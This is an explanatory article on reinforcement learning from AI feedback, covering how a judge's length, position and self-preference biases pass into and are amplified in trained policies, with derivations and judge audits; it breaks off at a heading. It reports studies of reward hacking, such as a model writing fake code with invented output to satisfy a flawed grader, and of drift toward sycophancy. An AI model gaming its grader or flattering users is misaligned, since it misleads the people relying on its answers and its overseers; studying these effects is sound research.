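# How a judge's biases pass into models trained on AI feedback, and what a dedicated reward model changes

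## How AI feedback trains a model, and the two concerns about it

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on grades that another language model gives to its answers. It is part of post-training, which developers do after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. They usually want qualities that no formula captures, such as helpfulness or a faithful summary, so they sample answers from the model, collect grades for them, and adjust the model to make well-graded answers more likely. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people grade the answers, which is slow and expensive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of the two methods from Google, estimated that labelling with a language model is more than ten times cheaper.

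The policy is the model being trained, and a judge is any model whose verdict on an answer is used as feedback. Some judges, called prompted judges, are general language models that follow a grading prompt. Others are dedicated reward models, which developers have trained to score or rank answers.

The method began with Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. They wrote a list of principles in ordinary language, called the constitution. Srivastava and Aggarwal's *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes two phases. In the supervised phase, the model answers a prompt, critiques its answer against the principles and revises it, and developers fine-tune the model on the revisions. In the reinforcement phase, the model produces pairs of answers, and a feedback model guided by the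 constitution picks the better of each pair. Lee and colleagues point out that the reward model in Constitutional AI learned from a mixture of human and AI preferences, so the results could not show how well AI feedback works alone. They tested the two kinds of feedback separately, and human raters liked the summaries and helpful dialogue produced with each about equally.

### One prompt through the pipeline

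In one example from those experiments, the policy was given a Reddit post and wrote two candidate summaries. The judge, a general model not trained to grade, received a description of the task, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the post with the two summaries numbered 1 and 2. The researchers took the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one, which gave a soft label such as 0.6 against 0.4. Because the order of the candidates can sway a judge, the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

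The judge has now compared two answers, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the link. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)* and assumes that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

A gap of 1 between two responses' scores means that the higher-scoring one wins about 73% of the time, and a 60/40 label corresponds to a gap of about 0.4. To train a reward model, developers adjust its scores until the implied probabilities match the labels. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the gap. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists this as a weakness of such models. Their scores have meaning only within one prompt, so a 3 for a poem and a 3 for a proof need not indicate equal quality.

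The policy update then pulls in two directions. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of its starting point. The first term asks for high reward. The second, the KL penalty, charges the policy for moving its probabilities away from where they began, and β sets the price. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the exact solution: the best policy takes each answer's original probability, multiplies it by exp(*r*/β), and rescales so that everything sums to one. Suppose the starting model produces two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 1. With β at 1, the optimal policy produces the better-scored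 answer 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.2, the ratio is about 148.

Several algorithms approximate that solution. The long-standing choice is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which needs four models in memory at once: the policy, its frozen copy, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much reward to expect.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 4, 6, 6 and 8, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The update makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and doesn't push the middle two in either direction. If a judge inflates every score by the same amount, the advantages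 don't change, because subtracting the mean removes the inflation, but a judge that adds a point for length does change them if the answers differ in length.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model as well. Its derivation runs the exact solution backwards. If the best policy is the starting policy multiplied by exp(*r*/β), then the reward must equal β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only gaps count. Developers can therefore train the policy on labelled pairs with an ordinary classification loss:

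$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the answer labelled as better, y_l is the other answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. β log(π/π_ref) can still score any answer, so researchers call it the policy's implicit reward. The labels can come from people or from a judge.

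### Distilled and direct feedback

Developers can connect a prompted judge to the policy in two ways. With distilled AI feedback, the judge labels a batch of answer pairs, and developers use the labels to train a reward model, then train the policy against it. The judge runs only during labelling, so developers can use a large one. The labelled pairs and the reward model remain afterwards. Lee and colleagues labelled with the large version of Google's PaLM 2 and built both the reward model and the policy from the extra-small version.

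The weakness of this design is that the reward model becomes stale. It was trained on answers generated by the initial policy. As training changes the policy, its answers look less like that data, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Developers can periodically label new answers and retrain the reward model, but this is slow.

Direct AI feedback uses only the judge and its grading prompt, with no stored pairs or reward model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the average of the ten ratings, weighted by the judge's probabilities and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For example, a judge that puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8 gives 7.5 before rescaling. The researchers argue that this method removes staleness, because the judge never learned from an early policy's answers. That seems right, but a frozen general model can also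 misgrade unfamiliar answers, and the policy can move towards them.

Direct feedback avoids the labelling and reward-model training, but the judge must read every sampled answer at every training step. For these runs Lee and colleagues switched to the extra-small PaLM 2 as judge to save computation, although on summaries it matched human labels only 63% of the time, against 78% for the large version. Judging has since come to require more computation. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the most accurate judges write long critiques and sample them many times, which takes up a large share of the computation at each step. The choice of design therefore partly determines how good a judge a developer can use, and a comparison of the two designs is not very informative unless both use the same judge.

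In both designs, people still write the principles or the grading prompt, choose the judge, and check the finished model. In the Google experiments, the researchers also tried several wordings of the grading prompt and kept, for each task, the one whose verdicts best matched human preference labels. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of frontier models, describes a larger human role. Subject-matter experts write the rubrics (lists of criteria for grading an answer), and the developers calibrate the judge's rewards against the experts' preferences. In a purely AI-labelled run, people do not overrule individual verdicts while the policy trains. If the choice of judge and prompt fails to prevent a systematic error, no one is in a position to catch it until the final checks.

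### The concern about inherited bias

A judge's random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, but errors in a consistent direction do not, and a policy can learn them as if they were part of the task.

*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) defines the most common biases. Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, and self-preference bias is a tendency to favour answers the judge itself generated. Position bias can only arise when a judge sees several answers together, and swapping their order offsets much of it. Self-preference is harder to deal with because the judge and the policy are sometimes the same model. In one of the Google experiments, on helpful dialogue, both started from the same checkpoint.

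Lee and colleagues, who recommend the method, give the best-known statement of the concern. In their paper's impact statement, they warn that a general model's biases may transfer to the preferences it generates, and that reinforcement learning may then amplify them. Transfer means that the policy ends up sharing the judge's bias, and amplification means that it ends up with more of that bias than the judge's labels contained. Lee and colleagues urge extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, where they would keep trained human experts as the gold standard. They describe both effects as risks. Their experiments measured which answers people preferred and which ones people found harmless, and neither measure would isolate a bias that had passed from judge to policy.

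Later surveys repeat the warning with different emphases. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* briefly mentions that AI labels, though scalable, may be inconsistent or biased. Srivastava and Aggarwal make the broader point that the quality and representativeness of feedback are hard to ensure, whether it comes from people or AI systems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey from a statistical point of view, has the most useful formulation. In its terms, RLAIF replaces the probability that a person would prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with the probability that an AI would. The rest of the pipeline stays the same, so any gap between the two probabilities distorts the training objective.

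A more specific version of this concern comes from medicine. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) tracked clinical language models as they trained further on medical text. An AI judge's preference for the models' answers rose early, when the models had picked up the register of clinical writing, and well before the answers' factual content improved. Scores from a detailed rubric instead followed the models' medical knowledge. The paper infers that the same judge, used as a reward, would reward a policy for sounding like a doctor. This is plausible, but the study did not train a model with the judge as its reward.

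### The concern about adapting to different tasks

The other concern is that training without a specialised reward model adapts less well from task to task. Surveys come closest to stating this when they discuss DPO. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) holds that DPO is simpler but generalises less well, because a separate reward model can learn general preferences, smooth over noisy labels and apply what it has learned to unfamiliar data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO's implicit reward with an explicitly trained reward model in five settings unlike the training data. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. A follow-up, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), tested one explanation, that checking an answer is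 easier than producing one, and found that it does not account for the difference in generalisation.

None of this is about prompted judges. DPO's reward is part of the policy and changes with it, while a prompted judge is separate from the policy and stays fixed. Applying the DPO result to direct AI feedback is therefore a guess, and may be a poor one.

Opinion is divided on prompted judges. *Echo-N1* (2025), a project on emotionally aware dialogue, supports the concern for one task. It found that strong general models could not reliably tell humanlike conversation from polite assistant prose, and it trained dedicated reward models instead. One of these scored replies without the surrounding conversation, and the policy trained with it learned to sound natural but stopped making sense. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues instead that leading models already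 receive extensive training for judging, so developers generally need not train their own judge unless the task depends on substantial private information. *RLSR* (2025) goes further and argues that a general judge opens new domains to training. Its example is the design of an M4 bolt, which a judge can assess against functional requirements even though a full set of programmed design checks would take far too long to write.

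However, *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, reports that dedicated models adapt badly because developers have built most of them for narrow domains. It describes generalist reward models as a promising alternative, such as DeepSeek-GRM, which writes out principles and a critique before it scores an answer. Distilling a judge into a reward model does not automatically help either. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models trained on AI feedback often generalise poorly, and attributes this to shifts in the data, noisy labels and training pairs too hard for the model to learn from.

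*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) includes a taxonomy with an axis that arranges ways of evaluating answers from "more general" to "more customized". Prompted judges appear to sit at the general end, with evaluation bias as their drawback, and reward models further towards the customised end, marked as task-specific and limited in generality. On a first reading, this suggests that a reward model gives up generality to fit a particular task better, which is nearly the reverse of the concern.

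A table in the same survey rates generalisation to unfamiliar data as high for model-based rewards and low for self-reward, where the policy grades itself. This doesn't clearly support the concern, because the model-based category groups language models acting as judges with trained reward models. Within that category, Pan and colleagues compare models that return only a number with models that generate a judgement, and they credit the second group with better generalisation.

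### Two meanings of "specialised"

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "specialised", which can describe a reward model trained to grade, whatever it grades, or one trained for a single task. *JudgePanel* (2026) handles these in separate steps. It first trains a compact model to judge in general. For a new domain, it then collects some 200 to 500 human-labelled examples and fine-tunes a small set of added weights, so that the model keeps its general skill. It adds the second step because training to grade had not made existing judges reliable everywhere. Skywork-Critic-70B, for example, does well on one standard test of judges, RewardBench, but poorly on another, JudgeBench.

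| Grader | Trained to grade? | Tied to one task? | What it returns | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted judge | No | No, the prompt sets the task | A choice or a score, sometimes with reasons | PaLM 2 as used by Lee and colleagues |
| Scalar reward model | Yes | Only if its training data are | One number | The distilled reward models of Lee and colleagues |
| Generative reward model | Yes | Only if its training data are | A written judgement, usually with a score | DeepSeek-GRM |
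| Task-specific reward model | Yes | Yes | Either of the above | The humanlike-dialogue model in *Echo-N1* |

If "specialised" means trained to grade, the concern implies that a broad reward model will beat a prompted judge across many tasks, which can be tested by giving both the same varied set of tasks. If it means trained for one task, the concern implies that a separate reward model for each domain will beat any single grader. That could easily be true without helping a developer whose policy has to handle every domain at once. *RLAR* (2026), which assembles rewards for several tasks together, starts from the problem that the right reward differs a great deal between domains and that methods built for a single task do not fully deal with this.

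Google's comparison of distilled and direct feedback cannot show which of the two readings is correct. Google trained each reward model on preference data from one task, so each was specialised in both senses, and tested the resulting policies on that same task.

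## What the mathematics says about bias passing from judge to policy

A little algebra is enough to show which of a judge's errors survive training and roughly how large they can grow. Split the judge's score for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* into three parts:

$$r_J(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

The true reward r* is the value that people place on the answer. The bias b is the judge's consistent departure from r*, and ε is noise that varies between readings and averages zero.

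### More labels remove the noise and leave the bias

Suppose a judge grades from 1 to 10, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 2, and adds half a point for length. In a single rating, the noise hides the bonus. Averaging 100 independent ratings reduces the noise to 0.2, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.02, but the bonus stays at 0.5. If anything, more labels make the bias easier to learn. Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, cite a finding that nine leading judges are equivalent to only about two independent ones.

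The contrast is starker when the judge compares answers. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 90% of the time, and 40% of the labels then flip at random. The preferred answer still wins 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the comparisons. In general, a preference *p* becomes 0.5 + *J*(*p* − 0.5), where *J* is 1 minus the two error rates, here 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. Gupta and Joshi give the same factor for right-or-wrong grades, where random errors multiply the training signal by *J*. As long as *J* is above zero, the signal is weaker but points in the right direction.

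Now suppose people choose the first answer in a pair 45% of the time, and a judge's bias adds 0.5 to that answer's log-odds. (Log-odds are the scale on which the Bradley-Terry model measures gaps between rewards.) A preference of 0.45 has log-odds of −0.20. The bias raises this to +0.30, a preference of 0.57, so the order is now wrong, and more labels from the judge won't correct it. In the 90% pair, the same bias against the better answer would still leave it winning 85% of the time. A bias of this size reverses close preferences, which are common when both answers come from one policy.

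Experiments on random errors only partly agree with the formula. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, where *J* is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

### The best policy under a biased reward

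The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective takes only a few lines to derive. For one prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Write *r(y)* as β log exp(*r(y)*/β), so that both sums fit under one logarithm. Let *Z* be the sum of π_ref(*y*) exp(*r(y)*/β) over all answers, and let π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*r(y)*/β)/*Z*. The objective then equals

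$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and reaches zero only when π matches π*, so π* is the best policy. Putting the judge's score in place of *r*, and assuming enough labels to average out the noise, gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r^*(x,y)/\beta}\, e^{b(x,y)/\beta}$$

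The bias has its own multiplier, and β acts on it exactly as it acts on quality.

If two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, and the longer one gets a bonus of 0.5, the policy produces the longer answer 73% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1. The table also includes two cases in which the shorter answer is better.

| True quality | Longer answer's share at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
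| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 62% | 73% | 99% |
| Shorter is better by 0.3 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| Shorter is better by 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 12% |

A Bradley-Terry judge with this bonus would choose the longer of two equally good answers 62% of the time. The policy matches that rate at β = 1 (transfer) and exceeds it at lower β (amplification). Lowering β shifts the policy towards whichever answer in each pair has the higher total of quality and bias, which helps in the table's bottom row and hurts in the middle row.

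The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a number has the same effect as dividing β by it. Two judges that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce different policies if their rewards differ in scale.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, generalise the two-answer case. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief, but their result covers any trait that an answer either has or lacks. If a share *p* of the starting policy's answers have the trait, training changes that share by

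$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where *m*₁ is the average of exp(*r*/β) among answers with the trait and *m*₀ is the average among the rest. The trait spreads exactly when *m*₁ is larger.

Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), a bias towards a trait changes the policy little when nearly all of its answers have the trait or nearly all lack it. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident in its own knowledge is effectively safe from this drift. That holds when *p* is practically zero or the training is gentle (large β), but stronger training can still make a rare trait common. With a bonus of 0.5, a trait found in 1% of answers rises to about 2.7% at β = 0.5, and to 60% at β = 0.1.

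Average scores also don't determine which answers the policy favors, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.3 against 1. If the two kinds of answer start out equally common, the share that agree falls to 45% at β = 2 but rises to 85% at β = 0.5, because the lower β gives much more weight to the few that score 3.

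Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect with public reward models. For each prompt in a set containing false beliefs, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then sampled answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. Their analysis concerns human feedback, and they see it as support for AI feedback, which would avoid the annotators' biases. But the algebra is the same whoever supplies the labels, so an AI judge's biases would also pass to the policy.

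Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* when they planted errors in an arithmetic grader. When the grader wrongly rejected correct answers in one format, the model dropped that format and caught up. When it wrongly accepted any answer containing "python", the model learned to write fake code with made-up output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean grader. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" did less damage, since a model can say "Certainly" and still do the sum. Gupta and Joshi summarise the size of the loss as the advantage a trigger brings multiplied by how often the model uses it at the start, which is similar to the formula above.

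### Which biases cancel

If a judge adds the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt, that amount cancels out in Bradley-Terry comparisons and GRPO advantages. Lamparth and colleagues note that it doesn't change the best KL-penalised policy either. But if a judge spreads its scores more widely for poems than for proofs, the larger gaps between scores train the policy harder on poems.

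Judging each pair in both orders does almost as well against position bias. Suppose the first answer deserves a lead of 0.4 in log-odds and the judge adds 1 to whichever answer it reads first. The first answer then wins 80% of the time when the judge reads it first and 35% when the judge reads it second. The average is 58%, close to the 60% that a judge without position bias would give, and averaging the log-odds instead would recover 0.4 exactly. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) more crudely counts contradictory verdicts as a draw, which is safe but discards information when the position bias is strong.

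Averaging the log-odds over both orders leaves some of the bias if the benefit of going first depends on the answer. If long answers gain 1 from first place and short ones gain nothing, the average still includes a length bonus of 0.5.

A judge's bias passes to the policy only if it favors some of the answers being compared over others, as preferences for length, confident wording and neat formatting still do.

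### Self-preference when one policy writes every answer

Saito and colleagues used similar reasoning to set self-preference aside. They argued that a judge's preference for its own answers distorts a ranking of different models but matters much less in RLAIF, which compares only answers from the same model. They are right about one version of the bias, in which the judge recognises the author and adds a fixed bonus. Either all the candidates get the bonus or none do, so it cancels.

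The argument fails if the judge responds to how an answer reads. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most of the judges it tested gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text the judge can predict well, whether or not the judge had written it. Answers sampled from one policy differ in how closely they resemble the judge's style, so a bonus for familiar text varies among them and passes into training.

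In one special case, the judge and the policy start as the same model. For answers of equal length, lower perplexity then means a higher log-probability under that model. If the judge's bonus is *c* times the log-probability, the best policy raises each starting probability to the power 1 + *c*/β before the quality term is applied. With *c* equal to β, this squares the probabilities, and a 60/40 split between two equally good answers becomes 69/31. Self-preference would then push the policy further toward the answers it already favored, making its answers less varied.

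How much of this happens depends on what causes self-preference, and the evidence is mixed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at the answers that were most predictable to each judge. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, it should have disappeared among these answers. It nearly did on a medical test, with a ratio of 1.03 (1 means no self-preference), but on a coding test the ratio was 1.48. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for answer quality and each judge's strictness, and concluded that familiarity was not a substantial cause. But its experiment removed the models' stylistic cues, so it does not rule out that judges score familiar prose higher.

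*Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that answer style influences self-preference, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), reviewing work since 2024, describes the effect as real but small, uneven and largely due to style. The part due to style is the part that does not cancel. So the cancellation that Saito and colleagues argue for probably removes some of the problem, and what remains may be small in the judge's scores.

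### How GRPO enlarges small differences

A small bias in the judge's scores can produce a large update to the policy, because GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 0.51, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.50. The mean is 0.505 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 would give the same advantages. If the four answers are equally good and the extra 0.01 is a bonus for length, GRPO pushes the policy towards length as hard as it would push it towards correct answers.

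*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from recommendation systems, where the reward is the share of people who named a recommended item. An item that one person in 40 named can earn the same advantage as an item that all 40 named, though the paper treats this calculation as a worst case. Under this scheme, training diverged on one model but went normally on another after a length control was added.

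The division also enlarges noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a prompt. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that after GRPO subtracts the mean, each answer keeps its own error minus the group's average error. If that difference outweighs the answer's true lead, the advantage has the wrong sign. Random errors give the wrong sign to different kinds of answer from one group to the next, but a length bonus always favors longer answers.

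This problem may get worse as training goes on. Suppose the true quality of a group's answers has a standard deviation of 1, and the bias is independent of quality with a standard deviation of 0.1. The bias then accounts for about 1% of the variance in reward. Once the policy has improved until the standard deviation of quality is also 0.1, the bias accounts for half the variance, and GRPO rescales the rewards to the same overall spread as before.

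The division is easy to leave out. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) did so with a reward model that gives fine-grained scores. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares answers and the result is adjusted for length, the policy's win rate rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. The change made little difference with right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics, which fits the argument, because the spread in those rewards comes from real differences between answers. Dr. GRPO, a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), drops the division for a different reason, which is that dividing gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the three methods entirely by how they handle the standard deviation. DAPO skips groups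 in which every reward is identical, but it would not skip the group in the example above, where the rewards differ by a hundredth.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also found a length effect that doesn't depend on the judge. Standard GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so it penalises a long wrong answer less per word than a short one. A policy can therefore grow wordier under GRPO even when the grader is neutral about length, so longer answers after training are weak evidence of a judge's length bias unless the comparison rules out this effect.

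### What a reward model in between changes

Given unlimited labels and enough flexibility, the reward model in distilled feedback would recover r* + *b*, up to an offset for each prompt. Nothing in the labels distinguishes r* from the bias *b*, so removing the bias requires outside information. For example, *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bias using a small set of human labels.

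Shapira and colleagues give a condition for a judge's bias towards a trait to pass into the reward model. They average the judge's log-odds in favour of the trait over all pairs in which only one answer has it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the judge's preferences, the reward model gives the trait a higher average score exactly when that number is above zero. A judge can favour a trait in most pairs and still have negative average log-odds. For example, if a judge favours longer answers 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, its average log-odds are slightly negative, and a reward model trained on its labels would score length slightly down.

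Smoothing helps, but probably only modestly, because the policy's training also averages over many answers. It should matter more with GRPO, where a noisy rating can change the sign of an answer's advantage when the group is small.

A real reward model also adds its own errors. Suppose a judge rewards evidence and, in the labelled pairs, the answers with more evidence are also longer. A small reward model can fit those labels fairly well by rewarding length. The policy may then learn to pad its answers, even though the judge was not rewarding length. The underlying difficulty, which Lamparth and colleagues describe, is that many reward functions fit the same comparisons, and more data of the same kind may not distinguish between them. An imperfect reward model could also miss a bias that the judge has. Shapira and colleagues' guarantee that the bias passes through holds only when the bias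 is large compared with the reward model's average error.

The KL penalty also helps keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are accurate, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains. A developer who lowers β therefore multiplies the bias and also risks the policy leaving that region sooner.

A prompted judge's accuracy can also drift, even when its weights don't change. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker, working without reference answers, that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones, because the stronger models' mistakes were harder to spot.

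### When an accurate reward teaches slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy alone does not make a reward model good for training. Accuracy measures how often the model ranks two answers correctly, but not how far apart it scores them. If it gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to produce, the policy gets almost no signal to learn from, even if the ranking is perfect.

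The relevant quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the current policy. The time needed to raise the true reward by a set amount provably grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the average initial reward variance across the training prompts. Cutting that variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times longer. A second result, proved for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, is that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one.

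Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with several rewards on a common scale. A large reward model stood in for human preferences. One of the training rewards ranked every pair as that model did but squeezed the scores together, giving a variance of 0.11. Another, trained on labelled answers from the policy itself, ranked only 66% of the policy's pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. The less accurate reward produced much faster gains. Across all the rewards, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. This advantage is limited, because with longer training on an imperfect reward, true quality levels off sooner and may fall.

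If a judge strongly favors long answers, its scores for a policy's answers vary widely, so the policy learns quickly, but partly in the wrong direction. Razin and colleagues saw something similar with RM-Gemma-2B, a public reward model that had the highest reward variance for every policy they tried. Training with it raised its own reward the most, but did not produce the largest gain in true reward because the model was inaccurate.

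These results offer one mathematical reason to train a dedicated reward model. In the Pythia experiment, reward models trained entirely on the policy's own answers had twice the variance of those trained only on other models' answers (0.63 against 0.31), and they ranked the policy's answers more accurately. A prompted judge that gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8 might also have low variance, although Razin and colleagues did not test prompted judges. Dividing by the group's spread, as GRPO does, would widen the gaps between those scores, but it would also amplify any bias and noise in them.

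The same reward model can also separate one policy's answers well and another's badly. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama models on the same prompts with four public reward models, and found that which reward model worked best depended on the policy. A reward model's success in one comparison may therefore reflect the policy it trained as well as its fit with the task.

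## What audits of judges and reward models find

An audit tests a grader without training a policy on its verdicts. The auditor takes a pair of answers, alters something that has no bearing on quality, and checks whether the verdict changes. Swapping the order of the answers tests for position bias, and rewording them without changing their content tests for length or style bias.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) made the approach standard and documented position, verbosity and self-preference bias in GPT-4 and other early judges. Saito and colleagues also found in 2023 that GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than people did. Those models are now several generations old, and newer audits cover more biases and more kinds of grader.

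### How a recent audit works

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested for 12 biases in 18 graders: seven prompted judges, four generative judges trained to grade, and seven scalar reward models. They started with pairs of answers that people had already compared. For the style biases, a Gemini model rewrote both answers, removing a feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. For example, if the question is whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger, the wrong answer might open with "Undoubtedly" or cite an invented textbook, while the right answer stays plain. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers dropped any pair where its judgment differed from the human label. For each style bias, between 291 and 397 of the original 500 pairs remained.

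The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. If a judge gets 80 out of 100 pairs right and 8 of those verdicts become wrong, its rate is 10%. Pairs the judge got wrong from the start are excluded to separate bias from a lack of knowledge.

This flip rate overstates bias in the stronger judges because it ignores verdicts that move from wrong to right. Across all the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 384 verdicts go from right to wrong and 291 go from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2 points of accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo had 1,087 go from right to wrong and 118 go from wrong to right, a net loss of more than 21 points. Some of Claude's flips are probably due to instability, and others may come from a bias against the added feature. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) separates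 these two causes by running each judgement five times with nothing changed, which shows how much the scores vary on their own.

### Length, position and style in prompted judges

When tested for length bias, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flipped 11% of its correct verdicts, DeepSeek-R1 about 23%, o4-mini 31% and the small model Qwen3-8B 41%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the stronger models' lower overall rates to reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning may be part of the explanation, but Kimi K2, which doesn't reason at length before answering, flipped 13% on length and matched o4-mini's overall rate.

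Position bias varies even more between judges. The better answer came first in the original pairs, and the order was then swapped. Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini changed their choice after the swap 8% to 10% of the time, Kimi K2 25% and Qwen3-8B 46%. Qwen3-8B was 86% accurate when the better answer came first, but much of that came from favoring whichever answer was first.

Attractive formatting sways even good judges. It changed Claude's verdict 22% of the time, which was Claude's worst result, and changed every prompted judge's verdict at least 12% of the time. Feuer and colleagues had language models restyle the answers to 500 difficult questions and also found fairly large effects, which differed considerably across four judges.

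They also measured how well a judge's scores on individual criteria explain its overall score. The unexplained part tended to be much larger than the effect of formatting. A developer who writes careful criteria for a rubric reward can therefore still get an overall score that depends on something else.

### Self-preference

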